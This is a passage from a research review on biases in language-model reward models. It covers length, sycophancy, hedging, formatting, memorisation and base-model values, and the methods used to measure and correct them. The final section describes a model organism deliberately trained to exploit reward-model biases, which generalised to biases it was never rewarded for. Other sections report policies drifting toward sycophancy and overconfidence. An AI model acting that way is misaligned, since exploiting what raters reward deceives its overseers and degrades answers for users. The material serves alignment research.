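Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the features' average correlation with preferences on the edited pairs was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The average for people combines opposing preferences, because they liked structure and disliked jargon. These averages support the claim that reward models generally rely too much on such features, but they don't show which preferences are mistaken.

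### What the votes and edits can support

The human votes are a weak standard for some of these comparisons. The study reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, after leaving out ties and three-way splits. Three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives

$$\tfrac14\times 1+\tfrac34\times\tfrac23=75\%$$

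The actual rates were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Some annotators called individual pairs a tie, which lowers the rate expected by chance, but annotators still seem to have agreed little about individual answers. If the majority vote on a pair is close to random, even a perfect reward model will often fail to match it. Agreement was clearly higher for structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), though the vagueness votes came from three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

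With one hundred pairs per feature, a typical figure also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Using four reward models doesn't reduce it much, because all four were tested on the same pairs and compared with the same votes.

The edits themselves sometimes changed more than they should have. The study illustrates length with two answers about exercise. The short one lists three benefits in a sentence, while the long one adds that 30 minutes a day is enough and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. A preference for the long answer could be a preference for detail. In the example for vagueness, the specific answer is written in prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points. Reward models strongly prefer structured answers, so some of their apparent liking for vagueness may be a liking for structure. (The appendix also prints the instruction for removing sycophancy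 where the one for removing structure should be, presumably by mistake.)

Double rewriting doesn't solve this problem. It cancels changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, such as corrected typos, but not side effects that occur only when the rewriter adds the feature. As Reber and colleagues acknowledge, there is no ground truth for a perfect rewrite, so someone has to read the pairs and judge them.

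### Tests with a known right answer

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they didn't need votes. Four of the models were recent and among the best available, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The test for length used grade-school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a wordy correct one of about 480. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. The older model scored the wordy answers too highly, while several of the newer ones often preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward length, and seem to have overcorrected.

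The effect of uncertainty is easier to isolate, because the researchers could add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer without using a rewriter. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. This matches the preference against uncertainty that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, but Fein and colleagues didn't trace the effect to any dataset.

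They tested sycophancy by having the user suggest an answer, using only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model then scored the suggested answer highest.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
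| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. These results are compatible with the milder ones from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who mostly tested an agreeable tone in answers about opinions. A reward model can give flattery no extra reward and still favor an answer that agrees with a user's factual error.

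Fein and colleagues also report two biases that they believe nobody had documented in reward models. In one, moving the correct answer option to a different place in a list changed how often the models preferred it, by between 2% and 28%. This is an error, because an option's position has nothing to do with its quality.

The other is a bias toward the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to a given language model, compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. Correlations of that size correspond to 4–16% of the variation in how the answers rank. But this test doesn't use edited pairs, so if one language model's typical answers are better,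 a reward model that scores quality accurately will also appear biased toward that model's style.

### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, **h**. The researchers averaged these lists over answers with a feature and over answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction **p** that stands for the feature. They then removed the part of **h** that lies along this direction:

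$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

If the final layer computes the score as **w** · **h** plus a constant, the correction changes the score by −(**w** · **p**)(**p** · **h**). It also removes anything else the model represents along **p**. The experiment therefore tests both whether the correction works and how separately the model represents the feature from others.

The length correction closed much of the reward gap between short and wordy correct answers. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The preference for unhedged answers weakened in all five models, and the effect of answer order shrank in three. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and didn't change after the uncertainty correction.

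The best amount of the direction to remove varied between models. In a separate test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well each reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its knowledge of the answer. Removing the whole direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing the whole direction lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10, but removing half raised it to 0.33, so the direction in that model evidently contained useful information about confidence as well as the bias.

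Fein and colleagues couldn't correct sycophancy with this method. Whenever it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or made something else worse. They also found no simple linear fix for the preference for particular models' styles. This is evidence that some biases share a representation with things the reward model should use, although a better choice of direction might separate the two.

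### Training on edited and mismatched pairs

Retraining can teach a reward model new preferences, including ones that no single direction would capture. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models to prefer the original winner. This reverses the usual association by linking the feature to losing answers. Training on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on the original RewardBench. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

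| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. For length, the models moved towards people's overall rate, but there is no good evidence that they agreed with people on more individual pairs. Agreement may have fallen slightly for structure and sycophancy, which makes sense because the models' skew already roughly matched people's on both.

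Under the Bradley–Terry model, this kind of training can overshoot. Suppose each of 1,000 training pairs has one answer with a list, and that answer wins in 655 of them. Adding 310 pairs in which the list answer loses makes wins and losses equal, which brings the score gap to zero, and adding more makes it negative. The method has no way to stop at the gap that matches people's real preference, so someone has to measure that preference first. The added pairs also have their own artifact. GPT-4o rewrote every losing answer and none of the winning ones, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's habits.

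Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used edited pairs to find and correct affected examples. They began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini change the length of the answers while keeping their meaning. In 47.4% of the pairs, most of these edits reversed a reward model's choice. Because the researchers selected only pairs with longer preferred answers, this figure isn't an estimate of how often length decides a choice in general.

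They then cut the longer answer in each affected pair to the length of the shorter one and trained the reward model to prefer the shorter original. They also added pairs of equal length in which one answer had worse content. The label on a shortened pair depends on how a reward model scored the edited answers, and no person checked it. The trained policy's average answer length fell from 2,048 to 1,118, and its win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. Its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for answer length, rose from 19.0% to 37.2%.

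The corrected reward model itself scored only about 50% on RewardBench, about what guessing would give. On a set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. The correction apparently removed a consistent error but did not make the model a good judge of these pairs. Kim and colleagues show that a correction can greatly improve a policy while hardly changing a standard benchmark score.

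An earlier method, proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2024, doesn't require anyone to name the feature. It relies on their definition of artifacts as features that don't depend on the prompt. For each prompt, they borrowed the two answers from each of two other prompts, which gives six answers and 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair. Eight pair an answer written for the prompt with a borrowed one, and the borrowed answer is labeled the loser. The remaining six pair two borrowed answers and are labeled ties. If one borrowed answer uses bold type and the other doesn't, training on the tie teaches the reward model to give no credit for bold type.

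With this training, a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it improved from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench. A policy trained with it had a length-controlled win rate of 52.49%, up from 33.46%, on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers. These gains are large, but they don't show that the artifacts are gone. The original pairs are still in the data, and a flexible model can learn that bold type counts only when both answers are relevant. The added pairs make this rule more complicated than a general preference for bold type, and that added complexity may be enough to keep a model from learning it. The method could also teach the model to ignore qualities people want, since clear writing is better than muddled writing whatever the prompt.

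### When a correction shifts the problem

A correction can reduce its target and still leave the policy worse off. Lamparth and colleagues call one version of this *reward bias substitution*, in which suppressing one feature pushes the policy towards another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in }y}{100}$$

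They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ, then tested the policies on new questions. One test used general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
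| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on open questions, and its stated confidence became less useful for predicting which answers were right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused these changes. There was no clear change in sycophancy.

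The policy became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. Lower accuracy accounts for about four fifths of the growth in the gap between confidence and accuracy, which rose from 0.24 to 0.43. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words and which reward models already score lower. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence, but it is less clear why accuracy fell. They didn't directly measure whether the reward model rewarded confidence during training. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and accuracy at λ = 8 is uncertain (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52).

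Another of their experiments shows that a correction can remove the overall correlation between reward and length and still fail. A method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 fits a curve of reward against length over many prompts and subtracts it from the reward. Suppose that answers to a simple question are about 100 tokens long and score about 0, answers to a complex one are about 500 tokens long and score about 4, and length makes no difference among answers to the same question. The fitted curve rises by 0.01 per token. Subtracting it removes the overall correlation, but an answer that is 20 tokens longer than another answer to the same question now loses 0.2 points relative to it. The correction has created a bias against length among answers to the same question, which are the only answers a policy chooses between.

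Lamparth and colleagues got a similar result when they applied the method to five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the overall correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. The average strength within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the models. In best-of-64 selection on maths problems, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing a direction, as Fein and colleagues did, worked better. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models. On AlpacaEval, it improved the selected answers for four models but made the answers worse for the fifth.

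Lamparth and colleagues also proved that this difficulty is general. They constructed four cases with the same test answers, reward model, correction and true quality scores, so any score computed on the test answers was identical in all four. Only the starting policy differed. After the correction, two policies improved and two got worse, and in each pair one policy shifted towards an unwanted feature while the other didn't. A benchmark of fixed answers can't distinguish these outcomes, because they depend on which answers the policy can write.

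To distinguish the cases, researchers can train a policy, or use best-of-n selection, with and without the correction, and then measure both the quality of the answers and other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all of this. Twelve showed that the policy's answers improved, but those works didn't adequately track other features. Even a thorough check covers only the features on its list, which is one reason researchers are interested in automated searches for features that nobody has named.

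### What substitution implies about how artifacts are stored

The length penalty was a separate term, and the reward model's own weights never changed. The substitution therefore doesn't show that the reward model stores length and confidence together in such a way that pushing one down pushes the other up.

A policy can shift even if the reward model gives no weight to confidence. For example, suppose the starting policy writes four kinds of answer, and the reward model only subtracts 1 for long answers, with β = 1. Each long answer's probability is then multiplied by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, before rescaling.

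| Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 40% | 24% |
| Long and confident | 20% | 12% |
| Short and hedged | 10% | 16% |
| Short and confident | 30% | 48% |

The length penalty raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 60%, only because most of the hedged answers were long. If the reward model also gives confident answers an extra 0.5 points, the penalty raises their share from 62% to 71%. The policy's confident answers tend to be shorter, so the penalty favors them unless the reward model corrects for this.

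In real answers, length can be related to whether the answer sides with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts whose posters other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore encourage a model to side with the user, although they found no clear sign of this in their training experiment.

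Substitution suggests that preference training leaves a reward model with several overlapping cues, each of which predicts people's choices to some extent. Training sets how much each cue counts in combination with the others. When developers suppress one cue, the correction leaves the others counting as much as they did in the original combination. In the carton study, training image classifiers against one cue likewise made them rely more on another. Fein and colleagues found that several reward models preferred plain answers to hedged ones, including Skywork-Llama-8B, the model used in the length-penalty experiment. Without the penalty, that preference didn't make the policy noticeably more confident.

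The direction-removal experiments are better evidence of how a reward model stores features, because they changed the model's internal numbers. Removing a single direction eliminated much of the effect of length and hedging but barely changed accuracy, so the models must represent these features at least partly separately from correctness. Agreement with the user seems to be more closely tied to correctness. When a user suggests the right answer, a correct response also agrees with the user, so preference pairs of that kind can't teach a reward model to distinguish agreement from correctness.

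## Training experiments: planted artifacts, held-out data and changed base models

A reward model that favours answers that agree with the user may have learned this from the annotators, from the particular answers they compared, or from the language model it started as. Tests on the finished reward model can't separate these sources, so researchers run training experiments in which they change one source, train again and compare the results.

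### Planting a preference for lists and bold type

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted a preference for lists and bold type in a reward model's training data. They started from 71,600 preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public collection whose answers GPT-4 had rated, and deleted the pairs that contained either format. They then collected answers that used one of the formats, made a copy of each without it, and labelled the formatted version the winner. They added a small number of these pairs to the remaining data, trained the reward model, and tested it on 200 pairs made in the same way.

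| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | – | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, about 100 pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%.

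After the deletion, no answer in the remaining pairs contained a list, so the reward model could learn about lists only from the planted pairs. These made up under 1% of the data, but the answer with the list won in every one, which makes the result less surprising. In an ordinary dataset, the answer with the list sometimes loses, and a planted preference would have to outweigh those cases.

But ordinary data can have just as strong an effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on unmodified UltraFeedback pairs, it preferred the version with bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and the version with a list in 92.5%. Deleting the training pairs that contained these formats brought both figures close to 50%, which is good evidence that the preference came from those pairs. It also removed 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell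 from 71.4% to 64.4%.

Zhang and colleagues take the 57.5% in the table as a sign that some preference for bold type remains after the deletion. But with 200 test pairs, that figure has a margin of error of about seven points. Another reward model in the same study, also trained after deletion, preferred the bold version in only 49.0% of pairs.

Pairs of this kind can also weaken a preference. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature, and pick each winner at random. Suppose a dataset contains 500 planted pairs in which the list always wins, and a developer adds 4,500 ties between a list and prose. Lists now win (500 + 2,250)/5,000 = 55% of these pairs. The best-fitting score gap, which previously had no upper limit, falls to ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Adding more ties brings the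 gap closer to zero but never makes it negative, so this method can't overshoot as adding losing lists can. It would also shrink a real preference for lists, so someone still has to decide that the feature is irrelevant.

Moya and colleagues also show that some ties help more than others. In a simplified model of direct preference optimization, the strength of a tie's effect on training is proportional to

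$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

where *m* is the lead that the policy's implied scores give one answer over the other. If the policy is already indifferent, the tie does nothing. Choosing the ties with the largest leads reduced reliance on the irrelevant feature about as much as a random selection did, but with fewer ties.

### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then tested how far a planted preference would spread to a policy, using a reward model trained with both kinds of planted pair. When they raised *n* from 1 to 256 in best-of-*n* sampling, the share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest for so many candidates, presumably because other differences between the answers also affected their scores.

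Training had a larger effect. The researchers started from a model that rarely used bold type and gave each method the same number of scores from the reward model. In the table, PPO stands for proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
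| Direct preference optimization, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Direct preference optimization, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

With one round, the reward model scores only answers from the starting model, which contain little bold type. With three rounds, it also scores answers generated by each new policy, so any increase in bold type gives the next round more examples to reward. Each round also measures drift from the previous round's policy instead of the original model. At the optimum, three rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by three. The odds of an answer containing bold type rose about 12-fold with one round and 99-fold with three.

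The planted pairs may not explain all of this increase, because the comparison has no run with an unplanted reward model. Zhang and colleagues did include such a run in a related experiment with a different starting model, and it also made lists and bold type more common, possibly because that model's better answers tended to be more structured. Another team had trained the starting model used in the table against a reward model fitted to a larger collection of ordinary preference data. The resulting policy used bold type in 41.5% of answers, more than any policy trained on planted pairs.

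The policies also appear to have improved in other ways, since their win rates rose and their scores on maths and programming tests changed little. But some of the rise in win rates may come from the same bold-type artifact. A language model judges the responses, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 89.5% of Zhang and colleagues' test pairs. AlpacaEval adjusts for length but not for bold type.

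### Planted cues in different training methods

Developers can also train a policy directly on examples, with no separate reward model. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, compared three ways of doing this: imitating the correct answers, direct preference optimization, and KTO, a related method that learns from answers marked good or bad. The researchers used three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and nine planted patterns. In one pattern, only the correct answers about a passage contained an irrelevant date. In another, the correct answer to every affected maths problem was between 1 and 5. Each pattern covered either 10% or 90% of the training data, which gave 162 trained models.

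No method was best in every case. On questions about a passage, imitation often scored 40–48%, while the other two methods scored 30–34%. On maths problems, the other two methods beat imitation whether the planted share was 10% or 90%. Raising the share from 10% to 90% reduced accuracy sharply when the planted answer was always "no answer", but in several other cases accuracy stayed the same or rose.

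The mixed results may partly reflect that Shuieh and colleagues measured whether the answers were correct, but not how often they contained the planted cue. A model that had learned to put a needless date in every answer would score just as well if the answers were otherwise right. The study also had no models trained on clean data. If a few hundred consistent pairs can teach a reward model to prefer lists, 10% may be enough to teach a consistent cue, and raising it to 90% may add little. The results are therefore more useful for choosing a training method for a particular task than for judging whether models learn planted cues.

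### How much of the reward gain was length

An earlier study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), examined the most familiar artifact, length, by changing the reward itself. Developers had noticed that preference training made answers longer, but had mostly treated this as a side effect of the algorithm. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to general questions; votes on Stack Exchange; and RLCD, whose preferences were generated by instructing a model to write better and worse answers.

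They grouped answers by length and measured how much training raised the reward within each group. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82, but the rise within groups was only 0.02, or about 2% of the total. The within-group share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because training raised the average length from 100 tokens to 230, leaving few groups with answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%. The rest of the gain reflects both length and whatever usually comes with it, such as extra detail.

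In the more striking experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that used no preference data at all:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length of }y}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer reaches a target length *L*, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models standing in for human annotators then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's.

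| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length formula |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

A preference for longer answers doesn't explain the WebGPT result. Training on the formula produced answers of only 118 tokens there, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced answers of 141 tokens but a win rate of just 48%. Training for length must therefore have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to make its answers longer by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT was 53%.

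They also changed the data, removing pairs until the longer answer won half the time at each size of length difference. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the correlation between reward and length went from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model but beat the ordinary trained policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Balancing wins doesn't remove other features that accompany length, so the reward model may have kept relying on those.

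To understand why reward models came to depend on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' predictions on individual training pairs. Confidence was low on most pairs. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the models predicted correctly with high confidence, and usually the shorter one in pairs they predicted wrongly with high confidence.

### What reward models memorise

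When a reward model correctly predicts a pair that it trained on, it may be applying a general rule or it may have memorised that pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training many reward models on different parts of the same data. For each pair they calculated

$$\text{memorisation}=\overline{P}(\text{correct choice}\mid\text{pair seen in training})-\overline{P}(\text{correct choice}\mid\text{pair held out})$$

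where the bars stand for averages over the models. If models give the winning answer a 90% chance after training on the pair but only 40% otherwise, the pair scores 0.5. If the chance is 90% either way, it scores zero, because the models could already predict it from other pairs.

The researchers trained 25 reward models on subsets of PRISM and another 25 on subsets of the English part of Community Alignment. Each pair of answers was in 20 training sets and held out of five. They kept each annotator's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn a person's tastes in training and use them on the held-out pairs. They described each answer by 84 features, such as its length, emotional tone and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' records about annotators and answers. A small network used the differences between the paired answers' features, and these records, to predict how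 well reward models would do on each pair. Its predictions explained between about a third and two thirds of the variation in the reward models' performance, depending on the dataset and measure.

The strength of the annotator's preference was one of the best predictors of memorisation. PRISM's annotators had rated each answer from 1 to 100. Among pairs the models had trained on, they did much better when the two ratings were far apart than when they were close. Among pairs they hadn't trained on, they did hardly any better. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good reward model should handle clear cases with general rules and save memorisation for difficult ones.

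This interpretation is open to question. The training loss for PRISM included the strength of the annotator's preference, which may explain part of the link. The link was also strong for Community Alignment, where the loss didn't include preference strength, although the researchers had to estimate that strength from prompts that several people had answered. It also isn't clear that a reward model should memorise close calls. If an annotator rated two answers 61 and 60, the label may be almost random, and memorising it would teach the model nothing about what people want.

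**Traces of how the dataset was made.** In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models weren't given those models' names, so they must have identified them from the text of the answers. They predicted that answers from generally popular models would win. When such an answer lost, they did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on other pairs. When the same model had written both answers, they did worse even on pairs they had trained on, which suggests that they relied heavily on telling the language models apart.

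It isn't necessarily a mistake for a reward model to recognise which language model wrote a response, since the reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the annotators' ranking. But a popular model's style, like the stock phrase in the earlier example, stops being evidence of quality once a policy copies it.

In Community Alignment, reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from annotators whose education had ended at secondary school or earlier. Nearly all of these annotators had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. They didn't differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised a trace of the recruitment wave.

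The evidence for this is weaker than for PRISM. Almost everyone in the second wave had this level of education, so the data can't separate the effect of education from that of the recruitment wave. The group may also have had different tastes. Movva and colleagues found in the same dataset that the preference for lists over prose varied with education. If about one annotator in seven belongs to such a group, a reward model may learn the majority's preferences and fail on new members of the group, even if it has memorised nothing about recruitment.

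**Rules applied too widely.** The models relied on length, complexity and compliance with the request more for unseen pairs than for pairs they had trained on. They seem to have learned that longer and more compliant answers win, and then memorised the exceptions. In PRISM, the winning answers in the most heavily memorised pairs were often very short, sometimes a single word, and the models also had to memorise cases in which a refusal won. They have no such memory to correct the rule on a new pair. A policy that is learning to score well constantly produces new answers, so the models would mostly score those answers by the general rule.

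The models did poorly on unseen pairs in which only the winning answer accepted the user's framing of the question without challenge. This suggests they hadn't learned a general rule in favour of such answers, contrary to the usual picture of flattering assistants.

These reward models had only 1 billion parameters. The researchers repeated a reduced version of the experiment with 3-billion-parameter models, and the results correlated strongly with those from the smaller models, with slightly more memorisation and little improvement on unseen pairs. They draw no conclusion about models with more than 10 billion parameters. They deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one. Developers who stop earlier should therefore see less memorisation.

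The links between features and memorisation are associations. The researchers held out pairs to measure how much the models depend on having seen them, but didn't change a pair's length or author to see what would happen. They also tried the sparse-autoencoder method that Movva and colleagues had used on preference data, this time with embeddings from a different model. They had difficulty reproducing the earlier features, and many of the new features were near duplicates. The features such an audit finds may therefore depend on the embedding model.

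### Biases that come from the base model

All the experiments so far look for the source of a bias in the preference data or the reward. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) kept the data the same and changed the language model the reward model was built on.

The researchers began with ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Psychologists have compiled lists of words about *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", and *communion*, such as "love" and "friends". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed when the question asked for the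 worst thing ever. In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one gave its top score to "Freedom" and the other to "Love".

The same difference appears in the language models themselves, before anyone turns them into reward models. To find the largest differences between two models, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities *p* and *q* that they assign to each possible answer:

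$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\ln q-\ln p)$$

The logarithms measure how much more likely the second model is to give the answer. The average probability in front filters out words that neither model would produce. With a small Gemma model as the first model and a small Llama model as the second, "Freedom" had the highest value, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, and the asterisks that start bold type had the lowest, at −0.51. Gemma was therefore much more likely to put its answer in bold, so models can differ in formatting before the developer of a reward model collects any preferences.

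The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two bases, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the bases narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking after about a third of the run. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the gap, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 pairs didn't close their gap with models built on either of the other two bases. The gap was also large in two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings.

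The reward models were trained on the same choices, so the annotators who made them can't be the source of the difference. Other annotators might have contributed, because Meta and Google had already trained the starting models to follow instructions. But the models show the same difference before that instruction training, which points to their original training on large amounts of text.

This doesn't mean that base models cause most of the biases in reward models. Questions about the greatest thing ever have no right answer, and preference data probably contain few one-word answers to them, so the scores have to come largely from the base model. The data should have more influence on how reward models score length and lists, because these differ in a large share of preference pairs. Christian and colleagues didn't test either feature.

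Their design does suggest how to find the source of a particular bias. A bias that persists when the same base model is trained on different datasets probably comes from the base, while one that appears in reward models with different bases more likely comes from the data. For example, all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, built on three model families, preferred plain answers to hedged ones. A quirk of one base is unlikely to explain this, although the families may have learned a similar preference from similar text.

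### Teaching a model what raters reward

In most of these experiments, a model could have learned each cue separately, favouring lists and long answers without connecting the two. It could instead have a general concept of "what raters reward" and fit each new cue into it. Anthropic tested this possibility in 2025 by training a model to exploit many odd biases and checking whether it would also exploit others. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and published the model and its data.

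The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents that described 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and to answers that mention a country's population in brackets, but lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. At this point the model had only been trained on descriptions of the biases.

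Next, the researchers trained the model to act on the biases. They had it write several answers to each prompt, some of them under instructions to get the highest possible reward. Each answer's reward was the number of applicable biases it satisfied, as counted by a program. The researchers then built preference pairs, using the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt as winners and the two lowest-scoring as losers. They left five biases out of this stage and removed any training examples in which a classifier judged any of the five relevant.

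After direct preference optimization, the model followed both the trained biases and the five held-out biases more often, although no training example had rewarded it for following the held-out ones. It had evidently learned something general, such as "do what reward models are supposed to like", rather than a list of separate habits.

When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the model only to copy the high-scoring answers, it satisfied the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often than before. They suggest that the filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant but the answer didn't satisfy it. Copying those answers would teach the model not to satisfy that bias. In a preference pair, usually neither answer would satisfy it, so the pair wouldn't teach the model to avoid it. The remaining difference would be that the preferred answer exploited more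 biases. This would explain why the two methods gave different results, but the researchers didn't test it by improving the filter.

The held-out biases were left out of the second stage only, and the model had already read about them in the first. In a harder test, the researchers gave the model news articles, one of which described a reward-model preference that had not appeared in training, and then asked about an unrelated article. They compared how often the model followed the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model and when it attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. For Llama, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. For Anthropic's original model, it grew by 11 percentage points over training. There is therefore good evidence that a model can apply the idea to biases it already knows about, but more limited evidence that it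 can do so for biases it has just read about.

The researchers also examined the model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. They found a feature that was active when the model acted on several different biases, such as adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films and encouraging people to vote, and also when it processed the documents describing those biases. This is consistent with the model having a shared concept that links the biases. But in the original Llama the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers didn't switch it off to see whether the behaviour would stop.

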